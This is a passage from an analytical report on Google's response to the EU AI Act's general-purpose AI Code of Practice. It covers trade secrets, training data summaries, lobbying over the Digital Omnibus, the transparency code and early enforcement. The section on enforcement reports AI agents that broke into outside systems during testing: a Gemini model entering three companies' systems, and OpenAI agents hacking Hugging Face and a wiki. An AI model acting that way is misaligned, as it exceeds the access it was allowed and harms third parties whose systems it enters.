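Walker might have had a better case against the Act itself. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says that providers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train their models. Copyright law normally applies country by country, so this would extend European rules to training in the United States. But Walker didn't make that argument in his statement, and Google could not have avoided the issue by refusing to sign the Code.

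**Steps that slow approvals.** The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A signatory assesses the risks itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must sign off on its risk framework internally at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office a report on the model by the release date. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

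This work could delay a launch, particularly if a test turned up a problem, but calling it an approval process is misleading. Walker may have been thinking of the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, some of which need an outside assessment before they can be sold. Those rules apply to Google whether or not it signs the Code.

The concern about exposing trade secrets has the most support in the Code's text. Competitors would be very interested in the report to the AI Office, which must describe the model's architecture and training method, include its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

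The public sees much less, because companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish and the Act binds the AI Office to confidentiality. The software association BSA was relatively positive about the final Code's protections for trade secrets, according to Agence Europe. The remaining danger is a leak or security breach at the AI Office, a real risk but a much narrower one than Walker implied.

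### The €1.4 trillion estimate

Walker also wrote that Europe could gain 8%, or €1.4 trillion, "annually by 2034" from AI. The numbers match those in a study by Implement Consulting Group. *The economic opportunity of generative AI in EU27* (2024) estimated that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to €1.4 trillion to the EU's GDP in ten years if adoption became widespread. Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that Google had commissioned the study (Brittin (2024), in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*). Walker does not mention this in his post, and he uses the top of the range.

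"Annually" here means that yearly GDP would be about 8% higher after a decade, not that the economy would grow by an extra 8% every year. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of Generative AI in the EU* also includes a more optimistic scenario of 10%, and a less favourable one in which workers struggle to move into new jobs. The headline figure covers the whole benefit of generative AI, so it can't show how much of that benefit the Act or the Code would put at risk.

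### Signing in full, in part or not at all

Google signed all three chapters without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed the Code. Meta had refused on 18 July. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Kaplan as saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google had made much the same complaint about scope in its lobby papers.

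Meta had another reason to object because it let anyone download its Llama models. The safety chapter expects a signatory to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is hardly possible once other people have copies. Kaplan had complained in February about hurdles for Western open-source models.

On 31 July Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, the most demanding in the Code. It called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "over-reach". Google could also have signed only that chapter. It signed the copyright chapter too, although copyright was the first of Walker's three concerns, which suggests that it found the final text acceptable.

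The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that did not sign could expect more inspections (Kroet, *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*) and would have to justify their own methods of compliance.

In return, a signatory gives up some freedom over how it complies. It has to follow the Code's procedures and deadlines, and the AI Office can check its conduct against specific promises. Google's trade association CCIA Europe said that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". That claim was most plausible in the first year, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

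Google has not published a fuller account of why it signed. It probably did so because refusing would have gained it little. The Act's duties applied either way, and the final Code no longer contained the two provisions Google had opposed most strongly in the known lobby papers. Nemitz and Oueslati had predicted in June that companies would complain and then comply. They noted that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them.

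## August 2025 to December 2026: what Google did after signing

Signing committed Google to produce several documents, only some of which are public. The technical documentation, the full safety report on each model and any reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Google publishes a summary of the training data, a safety framework, and model cards, which are short documents that accompany a release.

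### What outsiders can check

The training summary is the easiest to judge, because every provider has to publish one and the AI Office has supplied a template. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the EU in November 2025, three months after this duty began to apply, so the later deadline for older models did not cover it. At first Google published only a brief list of data types, such as crawled, licensed and user data, in the model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that this was far less detailed than the template requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI still had no summary in the required form in March 2026.

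Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026, about eight months after the release and a month before the Commission could impose fines. The date is consistent with critics' earlier suspicion that companies were waiting for enforcement to start, but also with other explanations, such as a slow legal review. The Act requires the summary, but none of the Code's three chapters does. The delay is therefore more relevant to Google's compliance with the law than to its conduct as a signatory, although Open Future also saw it as a failure to honour the Code.

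In the summary, Google says that it trains models on data from its users, including their chats with Gemini, and on synthetic data from other Gemini models. It discloses much less about outside sources. Google names no large public datasets, although the template calls for a list of them. It identifies the most relevant websites it crawled only by broad sector (education, government, law and research), so a newspaper could not tell from the summary whether Google had used its articles.

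In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin found 39 summaries from various providers and graded 38 of them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly C grades for transparency, and C- to D for usefulness. The lab had trouble finding Google's summary and criticised the company for covering a whole family of models in one document, when Anthropic and Mistral had published separate ones. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. (Harshvardhan Pandit of the lab also co-wrote the March article, so these are not two independent assessments.)

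More detail is clearly possible, since Blankvoort and colleagues gave passing grades to four of the five summaries they reviewed, most of them from open-source developers. Google may be reluctant because it has more to fear from competitors and lawsuits than those developers do, but the Act has no exemption for such concerns. The Commission's template causes some of the vagueness by accepting wide ranges for the amount of data.

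The Act also requires a policy for complying with copyright law, though the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of it. Google says in its training summary that its common crawlers obey robots.txt, and that website owners can use a control called Google-Extended to keep their content out of Gemini's training. An owner can check part of this by blocking Google's crawlers and looking for visits in the server logs, but can't check whether Google got copies of the same pages in someone else's dataset. Google says only that its unlicensed private datasets cover subjects such as educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. The check on third-party datasets that the drafters removed from the Code would have applied to this kind of material.

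Google-Extended does not cover the AI summaries in Google's search results. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether publishers can refuse to supply content for those summaries without losing access to Google Search, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU will investigate Google over how it uses online content* (2025). The investigation falls under competition law, not the AI Act.

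Outsiders can judge Google's technical documentation only from its model cards, which overlap with what Google must give the AI Office on request but can be thin. A few months before Google signed the Code, Fortune reported that the governance expert Kevin Bankston had called the safety information in the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Google had released the model before publishing the card. The company denied breaking earlier promises and said a fuller technical report would follow.

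The Code also requires a written framework for managing systemic risk. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, had published its own Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It describes levels of capability at which a model could become dangerous without stronger safeguards. In September 2025, two months after Google signed, the division added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. The Code may have prompted that change, but Google could have planned it anyway. Outsiders can read in the framework what Google has promised to test, but they would need the full safety report that goes to the AI Office to judge whether it tested a model properly.

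### Simpler rules and the Digital Omnibus

Meanwhile, Google was asking for fewer and simpler rules. In October 2025 Debbie Weinstein said that the EU had passed about 100 internet laws since 2019 and that many overlapped or contradicted each other. She made no specific proposals, according to PYMNTS's *Google’s Top Europe Executive Calls for Simplified AI Rules* (2025).

Weinstein went a little further in Brussels the next month, the day after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. She called the package "a step in the right direction" but wanted the EU to do more to harmonise redundant rules, give businesses more time and clarity before they must comply, and consider the effects of digital rules on users. She also asked for a clear regime for training AI models, based on existing regulation. Google had made a similar argument in 2020 about existing laws.

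As evidence of harm, Weinstein listed AI products delayed in Europe, including Meta's multimodal Llama models, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode and two of Google's own search features. The Meta and OpenAI delays date from 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They may show that European rules in general deter launches, but they don't show what complying with those duties costs.

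In Germany, Google's requests were about who would enforce the Act. In March 2025 the company sent members of parliament a five-page paper on the national implementing law, according to the Bundestag register. A separate entry, Google Germany's *Harmonisierung internationaler Regelungen zu KI basierend auf einem risikobasierten Ansatz* (2025), called for consistency between the AI Act and international agreements such as those of the OECD and the G7. It listed six papers that Google sent between October 2024 and May 2025 to recipients including the Chancellery and the ministries for the economy, finance and digital affairs.

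Germany can't change Google's duties for Gemini as a model, because the AI Office supervises those. But German law affects who supervises many of the products that Google's customers build. A bank and a hospital using the same Gemini-based software could face different authorities, and Google doesn't want the 16 German states to add more.

The EU gave final approval to its amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists no change to the duties for general-purpose models. The amendments mainly deal with AI systems and their supervision:

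- The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where similar rules already apply to products such as medical devices and toys.
- Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act.
- The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing, border management, the courts and finance, where national authorities remain responsible.
- Providers have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, which is less extra time than the Commission had proposed.

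The EU also postponed rules for high-risk systems. For example, from December 2027, certain organisations that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The original date was August 2026.

Google got some of what it wanted. The changes for medical devices and other products reduce overlaps, and the delay gives businesses more time. Supervision by the AI Office should also spare Google from dealing with authorities in 27 countries over most uses of the Gemini app. But Google's duties as the provider of the underlying model are unchanged, and the shorter deadline for marking content went against Weinstein's call for more time.

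In January 2026, before the amendments were final, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said the Digital Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies. They called the plan to reopen the AI Act, data protection law and other rules an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights, and alleged that Google and Meta had engaged with far-right politicians as part of their lobbying. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer such allegations, invited Google to respond and received no reply.

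The groups based their argument partly on similarities between the companies' messages and the Commission's. These similarities are limited evidence of influence, because the Commission and many European businesses also wanted less regulation. Google's silence doesn't show whether the companies influenced the Commission.

### Google signs the transparency code

In July 2026, Google agreed to a second AI code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It helps companies comply with a different part of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that these rules require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes. The code covers marking by providers and labelling by deployers. Under its first draft, from December 2025,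 providers were to combine several marking techniques because no single one is reliable enough.

Google already had two suitable techniques. It supports C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits, but that record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to another service. SynthID, Google's watermark, makes small changes to the content itself that people don't notice but a detector can often still find after the record is gone.

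On 24 July, Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google was working with Apple, OpenAI, Nvidia and others to spread SynthID across the industry. In 2023, Google had wanted watermarks to remain voluntary. By 2026 it had less reason to object, since it had built the technology and could benefit if other companies used it to comply with EU rules.

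Massin supported transparency but warned that people would find it harder to get clear information if online content were "flooded with overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures". The concern is reasonable for visible labels, since a single video could carry one from its creator, another from the platform and a legal notice. It doesn't apply to watermarks such as SynthID, which viewers can't see. Massin did not name any provision of the code that would cause the problem.

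Like Kent Walker a year earlier, Massin said that Google would sign, warned that regulation could hurt Europe's competitiveness and promised to work with the authorities. But Walker raised objections about copyright, approvals and trade secrets, and estimated the economic gains from AI. Massin began with Google's transparency tools and concentrated on confusion among users. The head of the Brussels team made this announcement rather than the president of global affairs, which suggests that Google considered it less contentious than Walker's.

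### Enforcement begins

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) explains that the Office can fine providers, require them to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

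The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Henna Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

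Virkkunen did not name the providers that had received the safety questions. She said that some had not received them because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Google did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had heard from the Commission. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute later said that MLex had identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. He gave them as examples, so it is unclear whether Google also received the questions.

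### The Gemini test and the reach of the Act

On 18 September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers not to disclose a security lapse.

Article 55 required Google to tell the AI Office about this only if it counted as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unauthorised access to three companies might not qualify unless, for instance, it caused serious damage or exposed personal data. Under the Code, which is more specific, signatories commit to send an initial report within five days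 of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack. Google would still have to decide whether the breach was serious.

OpenAI's record shows how much this judgment matters. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, but filed no formal report on a May incident involving the software registry RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did file a report about agents that took over a German-language wiki, though the Commission would not say when. A Commission spokesman said incident reports are "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

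act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company therefore has little to lose by reporting a doubtful case. It is not publicly known whether Google reported any.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts testing incidents outside the AI Office's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation" and said there was no clear consensus on unreleased models. It also reports the Commission's position that the duties on systemic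 risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will pass the computation threshold can arise long before release, and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a test that reaches real companies by accident fits that definition poorly.

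If Google was testing a model already on the EU market, the exclusion would be hard to invoke. If the model was unreleased, Google would have a better argument, and the power to withdraw or recall a model would be of little use. Speaking about OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the same commitments under the Code as Google, Pandit suggested that regulators could check whether companies were keeping those commitments, including the one to reassess risks after a serious incident. He suggested they could also clarify whether a developer might have to restrict a model's internet access until it had fixed the problem.

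The incidents have also revived the debate about liability. Gori noted that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and the MEP Brando Benifei wants a new one. While the EU was writing the Act, Google asked it to leave liability law unchanged.

In public, the Commission has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. A week before Google's disclosure, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies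 had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

In November the Commission asked the same two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The account of these questions in Uuk's newsletter does not mention Google. The AI Office may have considered Google's case less serious, or dealt with the company privately.

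The only enforcement reported up to early December 2026 was requests for information, with no fines or recalls. In an open letter that November, campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, including by evaluating models and removing them from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their models, such as the amount of computation used and the results of safety tests.
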